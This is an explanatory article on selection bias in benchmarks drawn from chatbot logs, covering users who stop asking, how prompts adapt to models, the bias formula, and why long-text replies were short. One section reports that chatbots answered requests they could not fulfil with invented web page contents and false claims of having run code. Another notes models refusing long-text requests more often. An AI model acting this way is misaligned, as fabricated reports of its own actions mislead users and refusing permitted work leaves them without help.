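# Selection bias in benchmarks built from real chat logs: requests users hold back and requests models refuse

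## How chat logs become benchmarks and where requests go missing

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers wrote many of the early ones by hand or took the questions from exams. Some newer benchmarks are log-based, meaning their tasks come from chat logs, the stored records of conversations between users and a chatbot. The benchmark maker selects user messages from the log, gives them to the models under test, and has other models (less often people or programs) grade the replies. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 tasks selected from more than a million conversations. Arena-Hard-Auto, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), contains 500 prompts selected from a pool of 200,000.

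Chat logs are an attractive source for benchmarks because they contain realistic requests, which exam questions rarely resemble. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 178 opening messages that users had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial agent for scientific work. Of these messages, 125 came with files attached, and the median length was 96 bytes in the shortest quarter and 6,217 bytes in the longest.

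A set of realistic requests can still have an unrealistic mix. A log contains what people asked one system during one period, based on what they knew or guessed it could do. They also had needs that they never typed as requests. Latent demand means the requests people would make if they expected the system to handle them, whether or not they type them. A request type is a group of requests that call on the same capability, such as writing a text of 5,000 words. If a type makes up a smaller share of the log than of latent demand, the log under-samples it, and a benchmark made from the log will usually under-sample it too.

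### Two public logs

Much of the public work relies on two datasets from 2023 and 2024. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the one million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* on their own website between April and August 2023. The site, which included the model-comparison service Chatbot Arena, was free and required no registration. Visitors could talk to a single model, to two anonymous models side by side, or to two models they chose. They accepted terms of use that allowed the researchers to release the conversations.

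The dataset covers 25 models very unevenly. Vicuna-13B, a small open model and the site's default, accounts for 490,712 of the conversations, and GPT-4 accounts for 7,304. Zheng and colleagues saw this as little obstacle to reuse, because "the prompts alone are already highly valuable" and other models can write new answers to them. Log-based benchmarks depend on that view, which holds only to the extent that people would have sent GPT-4 the same prompts they sent Vicuna.

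WildChat, a project of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 through a page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face if they agreed to share their transcripts. The version that *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, has an open licence and runs to July 2025. Its last months show huge spikes in daily conversations, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024.

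*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as mainly a record of people evaluating models, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and WildChat as closer to real user needs. Zheng and colleagues warn that most of their visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. Neither dataset is a sample of the general public, or even of the people who pay for a chatbot at work.

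### From a need to a test item

Suppose someone at a small charity needs a 5,000-word report for a funder. If a chatbot stopped after 800 words the last two times she asked for a long text, she may write this one herself or use another service. Either way, the first chatbot's logs won't show that she decided not to ask it.

If she does ask, experience may also shape how she words the request. She might ask for an outline, or for one section at a time, and the log would then contain several requests for short texts when she needed one long text. User adaptation is a change in what people ask, or in how they ask it, caused by what they have learned about the system.

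The model may then write the requested report, write something much shorter, or refuse. A refusal is a capability refusal if the reply states that the model cannot do what was asked, and a policy refusal if it states that the model will not, on grounds of safety or rules. The user can accept the reply, push back, rephrase or close the window, so any next message depends partly on the model. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 multi-turn WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback on the previous reply, most of it negative, in 30 of the 34 second messages. The sample is small and, because it includes only multi-turn conversations, leaves out everybody who gave up after one reply.

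The service then stores the conversation if its terms and the user's consent allow it. The publisher of the log filters it. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations with personal information and deliberately kept the unsafe ones. Researchers who later use the log may remove more. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excludes conversations in which the model refused immediately and those labeled adversarial or explicit in WildChat.

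The benchmark maker makes the last selection. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000, then dropped 22 because at least one of their nine models had declined the request on safety grounds. They wanted every model to face identical tasks, and they acknowledge that their benchmark therefore does not cover requests near a vendor's safety boundary. The 22 requests had passed every earlier step, since users had typed them and the service had stored them.

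*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this last stage in unusual detail. The researchers started with 450,766 raw calls to OpenClaw, an agent that edits files and runs commands for developers, and grouped them into 110,170 sessions, of which 76,155 involved tools. Cleaning left 40,713 sessions. After screening for quality, privacy and whether a program could check the result, 281 tasks remained.

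Lv and colleagues checked whether losses on that scale had distorted the mix of tasks. They compared the final tasks with the 76,155 tool-using sessions by task type, number of user turns, number of tools available and number of tool calls. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap. The largest value was 0.0448, so the benchmark closely resembles its source on these four features. The check is weaker at detecting differences within a category. For example, the pipeline removes tasks that call for subjective or aesthetic judgment, and a count by task type may not show that loss.

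A more basic limit is that the comparison begins with the log. The overall chance that a need of type x ends up as a prompt is its inclusion probability, s(x), and it is a product of the chances at each step:

s(x) = P(asked) × P(stored, if asked) × P(published, if stored) × P(selected, if published)

Anyone with the raw log can estimate the later factors, as Lv and colleagues did for their sessions. The first factor can't be estimated from the log, because the log doesn't count the needs that people kept to themselves. Even a benchmark that matches its log perfectly can therefore have an s(x) that varies widely between request types.

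### What selection does to an average score

How much this matters depends on what the missing requests would have shown. Suppose:

1. Type x makes up a share p(x) of latent demand.
2. A need of type x enters the benchmark with probability s(x).
3. The model under test has an average score of q(x) on type x, and this average is the same for the requests that enter as for those that do not.

Write E for an average over latent demand, so that E[q] is the score the model would get if the benchmark sampled needs evenly. In the benchmark, type x has the share p(x)s(x)/E[s]. The average score there is therefore

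E_log[q] = E[s·q] / E[s]

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so E[s·q] = E[s]·E[q] + Cov(s, q). Putting this into the line above gives

E_log[q] = E[q] + Cov(s, q) / E[s]

The second term is the bias. It is zero when inclusion and score are uncorrelated, as when every type has the same chance of inclusion, however small, or when the model does equally well on everything. If people mostly bring requests that the model handles well, the covariance is positive and the average score from the log is too high. The covariance can also be negative, because a user who rephrases a failed request four times may leave five prompts in the log. The same algebra covers this case if s(x) is read as the expected number of prompts per need.

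The formula depends on the third assumption, that q(x) is the same for logged and unlogged requests of the same type. If the long texts that people still ask for are the easy ones, this assumption fails, and the types need to be divided more finely before the formula applies.

Survey statisticians have used this result for years, because people who answer a questionnaire also select themselves. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, writes the bias as the correlation between response probability and the measured quantity, times the standard deviations of both, divided by the mean response probability. This is equivalent, since a covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. About 170,000 people out of 12.8 million adults completed a Dutch web survey in 2006, so the mean response probability was 0.013. Bethlehem calculates that the error in such a survey could,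 in the worst case, reach 8.6 standard deviations of the measured quantity, compared with 0.8 for a random sample in which 60% respond. Chat logs resemble the web survey, but nobody knows the total number of needs, which is the denominator for the response probability.

The maximum possible bias is a poor guide to the bias that usually occurs. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies in which the nonresponse rate had very little correlation with the measured bias. It also describes a comparison in which a five-day poll with a 25% response rate and a more thorough poll with a 50% rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items. So a low inclusion rate alone is not a reason to discard a log.

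In a more worrying case from the same review, people who volunteer also answer surveys more readily, so surveys overestimate volunteering. This happens within demographic groups too, so the conventional corrections by age or sex cannot remove the error. The trait that gets people into the sample is closely tied to the trait under study. A chat log has a similar problem if users hold back requests because the model is bad at them. The log then lacks evidence of the weakness that the benchmark should detect.

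Collecting more data in the same way does not remove selection bias. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews an exact formula for the error by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. The error depends on the correlation between being in the sample and the measured quantity, the fraction of the population sampled, and how much the quantity varies. Random sampling keeps the correlation close to zero by design. When people select themselves into the sample, the correlation can be larger, and a large sample then gives a wrong estimate with a narrow margin of error.

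### A ranking that reverses

In this invented example, 90% of needs are for short texts and 10% are for long ones. Users request every short text they need but only one in four of the long ones, because they have learned not to expect much. Four in five requests of either kind survive storage, filtering and selection, so s, the share of needs that reach the benchmark, is 0.8 for short texts and 0.2 for long ones. For every 100 needs, the benchmark receives 90 × 0.8 = 72 prompts for short texts and 10 × 0.2 = 2 for long ones. Long texts therefore make up 2/74, or 2.7%, of the benchmark.

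Two models take the test. Model A is slightly better at short texts and poor at long ones; model B is decent at both.

| | Short texts | Long texts | Average on the log | Average over needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.884 | 0.840 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.862 |

Model A scores higher on the log, but model B scores higher on the needs. The log overstates A's score by 0.044 and B's by 0.013, and the difference of 0.031 is larger than B's true lead of 0.022. If the log had overstated both scores equally, the ranking would still have been correct. In general, the error in the gap between two models is Cov(s, qA − qB)/E[s], so the ranking can be wrong when the models differ most on the types that the log under-samples.

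The reversal can occur even when the log contains some long texts. B moves ahead once they exceed about 4.8% of the prompts, which in this setup requires s for long texts to rise from 0.2 to just over 0.36. A log of a million prompts in the same proportions would still put A ahead, with more confidence.

The example also assumes, for illustration, that A is weak where the earlier chatbot was weak. If a new model is as good at long texts as at short ones, its average score is unbiased no matter how few long texts the log contains, but the benchmark will understate its advantage over rivals that still do worse on long texts.

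### Three targets for one benchmark

Whether 2.7% is the wrong share of long texts depends on what the benchmark is for, and there are at least three reasonable answers.

One target is present use, meaning how well a model would handle the requests people now send. For this target the log's proportions are the right ones, and in the invented example A really is the better model for the existing traffic. Lv and colleagues explicitly aim at this target. Besides a plain average over their 281 tasks, they define a score that weights each category by its share of deployed sessions, which they describe as an estimate of "observed-demand performance". They also compared their benchmark with 11,638 later sessions that had contributed no tasks. Its divergence from these sessions was 0.120, compared with 0.336 for the closest of the other benchmarks they measured. This is good evidence that the tasks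 reflect what OpenClaw users ask for, but the later sessions come from the same product and would reflect any reluctance its users had acquired. Lv and colleagues claim only that their benchmark aligns with one deployed population.

Even a benchmark of present use has to sample the population it is meant to represent. A log from K-Dense Web can be a fair sample of the site's traffic, but Brueckner and colleagues caution that this traffic is not a random sample of science. It is also doubtful that visitors to a free research demo in 2023 represent the users of a commercial assistant today.

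Another target is latent demand, which matters when deciding whether a new model would be worth more to people than the old one. Part of a better model's value lies in requests that nobody bothered to send before. Lin and colleagues touch on this when they explain why WildBench needs regular updates: "as models evolve, they unlock new user applications". Updating helps, but with a delay, because users have to discover what the new model can do before they send those requests. A benchmark of latent demand should contain each type of request in the proportion given by p(x), which the log does not reveal. Weighting the prompts can move a sample towards p(x) if p(x) is known from another source and the sample includes some prompts of every type.

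The remaining target is the full range of capabilities, including those that few people need. A developer looking for weak spots, or a regulator worried about a rare and dangerous skill, has little use for an average weighted by any kind of demand. They want enough items to measure each capability, and probably a separate score for each. A single score that gave short and long texts equal weight would be 0.60 for model A and 0.79 for model B, a much wider gap than on either of the other two targets. Lv and colleagues also partly address this target by reserving a minimum number of tasks for rare categories, but they can do so only for categories that someone has asked OpenClaw to handle.

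## Whether users change their requests as they learn a model's limits

If users adapt to a model's limits by making a type of request less often, that type's inclusion probability falls. If they only reword the request, the prompts in the log change but the mix of request types stays the same. The evidence that users change their wording is much better than the evidence that they change what they ask for.

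### An experiment with image generators

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 experiment that randomly assigned people to image generators of different quality and recorded their prompts. Each participant saw one of 15 target images and tried to reproduce it by describing it in words. One group used OpenAI's DALL-E 2, another its successor DALL-E 3, and a third DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt. Participants did not know which system they had. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the generator processed each prompt independently of earlier ones. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. After exclusions, the sample contained 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

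The researchers used CLIP, a neural network that represents images as vectors, to score each image by its similarity to the target. The same prompt produces a different image each time, so they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores. People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer on average, and this gap widened over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up almost the same proportion of both groups' prompts, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

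Part of the higher score came from the better model and part from the better prompts. To separate them, Jahani and colleagues used replay, meaning that they gave prompts written for one model to the other:

1. They ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 2 to get a baseline.
2. They ran the same prompts on DALL-E 3. The score rose by 0.0084, which is 51% of the total gain. This is the model effect, since only the model changed.
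3. They ran the DALL-E 3 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. The score was another 0.0079 higher, which accounts for the other 49% after rounding. This is the prompting effect, since only the prompts changed.

The researchers generated all these images in the same period, several weeks after the experiment, so that later changes to the models could not distort the comparison. They also ran the DALL-E 3 group's prompts on DALL-E 2. The gain there was only 0.0020, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the extra description helped only when the model could use it.

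The estimate of the prompting effect is much less certain than that of the model effect because it compares prompts by different people, while the model estimate compares the same prompts on two models. The prompting effect's p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or from a small part of the total gain to nearly all of it. Under two other ways of scoring the images, prompting accounted for 45% and 56% of the gain. An even split is therefore a reasonable but rough central estimate for this task.

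A benchmark maker who had only the DALL-E 2 prompts would have measured an improvement of 0.0084, about half of what users got. The bias formula assumes that logged and unlogged requests of the same type have equal scores. That assumption fails here because people describe the same picture differently to a better model.

Having a program rewrite old prompts for a new model may not repair them. The third group, whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote for DALL-E 3, scored only 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group, so rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which is harmful when the goal is to copy a particular picture. A rewriter that knew the user's goal might do better.

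Because the researchers chose the target pictures, the experiment shows changes in how people ask but cannot show changes in what they ask for. Participants who thought a picture was too hard for DALL-E 2 could not choose an easier one. Participants also had unusually good conditions for learning, since they had a reason to keep trying and could see the target next to every result. Someone who asks a chatbot for a summary usually has no ideal summary to compare it with.

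### Effort can rise or fall as models improve

Jahani and colleagues also offer a formal model of why people adapt. Let θ be the model's capability, s the user's skill (a single number, unrelated to the inclusion probability s(x)), h the effort the user puts into prompting, and k the cost of a unit of effort. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsh)

and the user chooses h to maximise Q − kh. A little more effort adds θs·e^(−θsh) to the quality and k to the cost. Setting these equal gives the best level of effort:

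h* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

The paper states that h*, the best level of effort, rises with capability, so a better model encourages people to put more into their prompts. The formula supports this only while θs is below e·k, or about 2.7 times the cost of effort. The derivative of h* with respect to θ is [1 − ln(θs/k)] / (θ²s), which is negative above that threshold, so further improvements in the model lower the best level of effort. Quality at the threshold is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

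For example, with s = 1 and k = 0.1, the best effort is 3.47 when θ is 0.2. It peaks at 3.68 when θ is about 0.27, returns to 3.47 when θ is 0.4, and drops to 2.60 when θ is 0.8. Quality rises throughout, from 0.50 to 0.875.

Another proposition in the paper, that skilled users gain more from adapting, holds only if ln(θs/k) exceeds 2. In that range, people put in less effort when the model improves, so the prompting effect is negative for everyone. The proposition therefore cannot explain why skilled users would benefit from writing better prompts. In the experiment, the prompting effect did not vary significantly with skill. None of this affects the measured split between model and prompts, which comes from the replays, not the formula.

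The formula is still useful for thinking about requests that people hold back. Jahani and colleagues assume that θs is greater than k. If θs is less than k, even the first unit of effort is not worth making, so the best effort is zero and the person does not ask. An improvement that lifts θs above k would bring this kind of request into the log for the first time. The experiment could not show this because everyone had to submit ten prompts.

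### Benchmark users who were told the limits

Some older benchmarks for task-oriented dialogue systems, which book restaurants and hotels, have a similar problem because their designers told users what the system could do. To build MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 such dialogues, researchers had one worker play the customer and another play the system, and they gave the customer a goal that the system could handle. In *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) named this distortion user familiarity bias, meaning that the customers in the data behave like people who know exactly how to use the system.

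To measure its effect, they asked 20 employees of a technology company to talk to GALAXY, a leading system trained on dialogues of this kind. Half received goals from MultiWOZ, and the other half received parts of those goals plus one or two realistic requests that the system did not support. A typical unsupported request is for a restaurant that serves gluten-free food and admits dogs.

Participants with the original goals completed 24 of 50 dialogues without trouble, while those with unsupported requests completed 4 of 49. GALAXY responded as if it could handle something it could not in 23.6% of turns with the second group and 2.4% with the first.

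Part of this difference was inevitable because the researchers deliberately chose requests that the system could not satisfy. The study therefore does not measure how often real customers make such requests, but it does show how badly a system can fail on requests that its benchmark leaves out. Nobody gives chatbot users a list of permitted goals, so a chat log would have the same bias only if users had learned, from experience or other people's accounts, to stay within the chatbot's limits.

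### What individual users do over time

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users through 139,535 sessions. They separated the task from the wording around it in each session's opening message. In "please help me write a story about a lighthouse", the story is the task and "please help me" is part of the wording. They converted each part into a vector and counted the part as a new type if its vector was far enough from everything the user had sent before.

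The 2,032 users with at least ten sessions spread over at least 15 days soon settled on a few types of wording but kept bringing new types of task. According to the fitted curves, the average user had tried 2.2 types of wording after five sessions and 3.5 after twenty. The number of task types rose from about 4 to about 14 over the same sessions, at a steady 0.645 per session.

Users steadily add new types of task, which is some evidence that they don't retreat to a short list of things that work as they gain experience. It is weak evidence about whether they give up on any particular task, because someone who stops asking for diagrams and starts asking for recipes still adds a new type. Zhu and colleagues also found that each request became more similar to the few before it as users gained experience. This did not happen when they shuffled the order of each user's sessions, so users narrowed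 their focus in the short run even as the total number of types grew.

People tended to keep the wording they used in their first few sessions. Those who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues interpret such patterns as priming by early experience. Their statistical model gives each user a personal baseline, but each user either did or did not write "please" early on, so the comparison is still between different people. People who are polite everywhere would produce much the same result. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish causes from their data.

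Users also did not converge on a common way of asking. The average distance between two users' wording stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one user's successive messages was 0.08 to 0.11. If users had all been learning what worked best with the same model, their wording should have become at least somewhat more alike.

A new model could change these habits. WildChat added GPT-4 about six months after GPT-3.5, and 246 users had more than three sessions with each. Their last few GPT-3.5 sessions closely resembled each other, but their first few GPT-4 sessions differed from those about as much as a typical newcomer's early sessions differ from one another. This fits the image experiment, in which people with a better model wrote differently. But these users chose to switch, perhaps because they had something new to ask.

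Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) also studied a commercial product in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which the previous section cited on WildChat's late spikes. They analysed 812,650 conversations by 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The logs did not mark anyone's first conversation, so they treated users as new if those users had not appeared in the previous three months. They sampled users by number of active days to get enough heavy users to study, and drew a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to represent the whole service.

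Over six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all conversations on the service, while requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. This shift is weak evidence that users were learning to do more with the chatbot, because individual users changed very little. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6% to 10%, and the share of tasks completed rose by at most 2%. Changes across the whole service were about three times as large.

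Most of the difference came from new users. Among people active on only one to four days, those who first appeared later in the period behaved differently from those who first appeared earlier. These people had hardly any time to learn from the product, so this trend must have come mainly from who was joining or what newcomers already knew.

One result does suggest that individuals narrowed their use. Copilot users pursued 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. They may have dropped what did not work, or tried out a new product and kept the uses they liked. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which tasks failed, and the study's measure of completion is too weak for that. Two human judges agreed about completion in only 62% of a sample of WildChat conversations. The labelling model often marked a conversation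 incomplete because the user had no definite task, as when someone typed only "Hi".

Hicke and Tomlinson also sorted conversations into broad categories, with nine purposes and thirty subjects. A person who switched from requesting long texts to requesting short ones would stay in the text generation category. If some people moved towards a category and others away from it, the changes would offset each other in the average. The finding that habits persist is therefore good evidence about the broad uses of a chatbot, but it does not rule out people learning to avoid specific requests within each use.

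### Who is in the log

In Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Copilot users, the differences between low-activity users (active on 1–10 days) and high-activity users (active on 26 or more days) were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. High-activity users asked for more help with programming and professional writing and less with travel, shopping and household matters. They also had higher completion rates for most kinds of task, with a difference of 19.3 percentage points for summaries. Many of these differences were present from users' first conversations, so practice cannot be the main explanation.

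People the system serves well have more reason to return, and each return adds prompts to the log. A benchmark drawn from the log would then overstate how well the model serves everyone who tried it. The size of this effect is uncertain because the completion labels are weak. Heavy users may also state their tasks more clearly, and the labelling model tended to mislabel clearly stated tasks as completed.

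WildChat conversations are more like those of Copilot's high-activity users than those of its low-activity users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the two services using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. For the mix of subjects, WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from low-activity Copilot users and 0.19 from high-activity ones. For the mix of purposes, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26. The table shows the percentage of conversations on some of the subjects.

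| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 14.9 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Home and car | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Even people who used WildChat on only a few days asked about programming almost three times as often as light Copilot users, and asked for creative writing six times as often. This is probably because Hugging Face, where WildChat ran, attracts people who work with AI models. Copilot is a useful comparison because it was a mainstream product, but its mix of requests is not necessarily closer to latent demand, since it was part of a search engine and attracted the kind of questions people type into one.

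WildChat also contains many prompts that appear to come from programs. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a 500-character opening as a template if at least 100 conversations shared it. Conversations with these templates made up 39% of the full WildChat-4.8M release, and the ten most common templates accounted for more than 15%. One template, which turns a short idea into a prompt for the image generator Midjourney, appears 145,547 times. Unlike most of the other common templates, it is not part of the spikes after August 2024. A random sample of the full release would therefore contain many near-copies of a few people's automated jobs.

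Changes in who uses a service also complicate comparisons of wording over time. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. A user might type "to English" instead of "translate this to English", or paste a text without any instruction. Politeness markers such as "please" appeared in 16.2% of all requests for information or action in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025.

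Part of this shift comes from follow-up messages, which rely on what came before and were more common in the 2025 sample. Among opening messages alone, the share that named the action still fell, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić interpret the change as users trusting the system to work out what they want. They also point out that ChatGPT's user base grew enormously between the two years, and that their study design cannot distinguish new users from existing users who changed how they write requests. Users also chose which conversations to share, perhaps picking successful or funny ones.

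The formula for effort is consistent with both the shorter instructions people give better chatbots and the longer prompts they wrote for the better model in the image experiment. A better model can make added detail more useful when results are still poor, and unnecessary when they are already good. This is only a possible explanation for the difference, because the two studies concern different tasks and neither measured effort directly. Whether people write more or less for better models, prompts from 2023 are an imperfect guide to how they would phrase the same request for a current model. If Šekrst and Karlić are right, a benchmark made of old prompts contains too few requests where the model has to infer the task.

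### Requests for things the system cannot do

Many requests in chat logs go beyond what the system can do, which suggests that users don't reliably learn its limits. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from WildChat, whose chatbot could only read and write text and could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier sessions. They used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations involving the programming language Python, then read the flagged ones themselves. In 450 conversations, the user appeared to expect something the system could not do. One person asked it to "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" and rejected the code it offered instead.

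The 450 cases show that users still ask for some things the system cannot do. A log can therefore reveal some weaknesses, particularly those that users have not yet discovered. The count is not an estimate of how common such requests are, because some of these users may have been testing the system and the screening missed an unknown number of cases.

The replies often did little to help users discover the model's limits. Only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal, nearly always a capability refusal. Replies in others contained invented web page contents, claims of having run a program, or code based on a guess at a website's structure. The table gives the four largest groups. Its last column uses scrambled internet addresses as a rough substitute for users.

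| What the user expected | Conversations | With an explicit refusal | Addresses with the same expectation in two or more conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |
| Calculation | 85 | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Images or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |

O'Brien and colleagues warn against taking the refusal rates at face value. For requests to calculate, run code or produce non-text output, they excluded conversations in which the user seemed content to receive Python code. This removed many cases where the model supplied a program, which raised the proportion of refusals among the remaining conversations. They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they missed refusals that were worded less directly.

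The last column is the closest these studies come to direct evidence that people stop making a request after it fails. Requests for images drew the most refusals, and no address produced more than one such conversation. The model could easily pretend to read web pages, and 18% of the addresses that sent a request to read one later sent another. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how many conversations came from each address. They had also removed near-duplicate conversations before counting, which mostly eliminated repeated requests for web access, so the true difference is probably larger.

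Refusals do not explain the whole pattern. Calculation and web access had almost the same refusal rate, yet requests for web access recurred twice as often. People may need web pages more often than calculations. O'Brien and colleagues also note that someone who is refused a picture may leave the service, whereas someone who gets a convincing fake has a reason to come back. Their data cannot show whether users stopped asking because they had learned the model's limits or because they had left.

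Some conversations show users adapting to a model's limits. One user asked for a picture of a pendulum, and the model gave several broken image links. The user then asked for a Python program to draw something similar. Other users pasted in the text of a page that the model had failed to open. If a benchmark maker took only these later messages, the need for a picture would appear as a programming request and the need for web access as an ordinary question about a text.

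### Learning, habit and turnover

A log can contain few requests of a given type because users learned not to make them, because users never got into the habit of making them, or because the people who need them never joined or didn't stay. These explanations can all be true at once, but they have different effects on later logs. If users learn quickly, a log from a better model will soon contain the missing requests. If habits are strong, existing users will bring the old mix of requests to the new model, so its logs will change slowly. If turnover matters most, the log will change when different people join, whether or not the model has improved.

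The evidence for learning is strongest for changes in wording. The image experiment shows a causal effect within a single session, and the WildChat users who moved to GPT-4 varied their wording again. Afterwards, most people keep to two or three ways of asking, which is consistent with habit. For changes in the broad mix of tasks, user turnover has the best evidence, because the Copilot study followed the same people over time and found that their tasks changed much less than the mix across the whole service.

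Experience on WildChat is unlikely to have shaped most of its conversations. After removing addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, so 73% of the conversations were the first from their address. The true share of newcomers was probably lower, because the count includes the late spikes of automated traffic and people change addresses. Many visitors probably knew ChatGPT already, and O'Brien and colleagues cite interviews in which programmers described learning what tools can do partly from other people's experiences. Users can therefore hold back requests from their first day on the site, and this would look like a stable habit in any study that begins with the first logged conversation.

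Users who leave are harder to study than users who arrive because they rarely explain why they left. Zhu and colleagues found that users who varied their wording more in their first few sessions stayed longer. An increase of 0.01 in the average distance between their early messages was associated with about 5% more days of use. A study of only long-term users therefore overrepresents people who experimented early. We can't tell from this association whether experimenting helped people find reasons to stay or whether people with varied needs were more likely to do both.

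User identifiers can show whether people who stopped making a request left the service, but not necessarily why those who stayed stopped asking. In a hypothetical case, 100 people join a text-only chatbot, and 20 of them ask for a picture in the first week. Nobody does in the second week. With identifiers, an analyst can check whether those 20 people left or stayed and asked for other things. If they left, turnover explains the missing requests. If they stayed, the analyst can't tell from the records whether they learned that the chatbot couldn't make pictures or needed only one picture and found it elsewhere.

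### Why a log cannot show a request that nobody typed

Even a complete log with perfect user identifiers, however large, would not show how many people needed something but didn't ask for it. Ten requests for diagrams could come from 10 people who needed one and all asked, or from 1,000 people who needed one, of whom 1% asked.

Tracking request counts over time cannot distinguish a change in what users need from a change in how likely they are to ask for it. If requests for diagrams fall by half, the need may have halved, or people may have become half as likely to ask. If requests double after a new model appears, users may be making requests they had held back, but the model may also have attracted designers, or its publicity may have given people new ideas.

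Random assignment of models would remove some of this ambiguity. With large enough groups, people using each model would start with the same needs on average, so a difference in their requests would show the effect of the model. Jahani and colleagues randomised the model but fixed the task. In the log studies, people chose their own tasks, but the models were not randomly assigned. An experiment that let people choose their tasks and randomised the model would still measure only the difference in how often people make a request of each model. If the group with the better model made 50 requests for diagrams and an equally large group with the older one made 10, then at least 40 requests would be missing from the older model's log, plus any that people held back from both models.

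## Long texts as a test case

Requests for long texts are useful for studying missing prompts because users often state the length they want and researchers have measured how much models write. When the conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M took place, most chatbots wrote no more than about 2,000 words at a time, a clear limit that users could learn.

### Why replies were short

*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with requests for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. The models wrote no more than about 2,000 words, whatever length the prompt requested. As requested lengths rose above 10,000 words, the average reply got shorter because the models refused more often.

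The researchers traced this limit to supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns from example replies. They made three versions of a set of 180,000 training conversations for the model GLM-4-9B, removing every reply longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. Models trained on these versions wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. Only 0.1% of the original conversations had replies longer than 2,000 words. Developers often train new models on the replies of older ones, which passes the limit on.

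Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 examples with long replies to the full training set, and the resulting model could write more than 10,000 words. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, it scored 80.3 out of 100 for matching the requested length, while the same model trained without those examples scored 0. Since only the training data changed, this is strong evidence that a lack of long examples had limited the length of GLM-4-9B's replies. The companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their training data, so this explanation is plausible but untested for their models.

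Companies also cap the length of a reply in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. *HelloBench* (Que, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's cap rose from 4,096 tokens for GPT-4o to 16,384 for the August 2024 version and 65,536 for its reasoning model o1-mini. In July 2024, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *GPT-4o Long Output* that most of OpenAI's competitors had caps of around 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. A reply of 4,000 tokens is about 2,600 words. Bai and colleagues checked that no reply in their test had reached a cap, so the caps cannot explain the 2,000-word limit they found.

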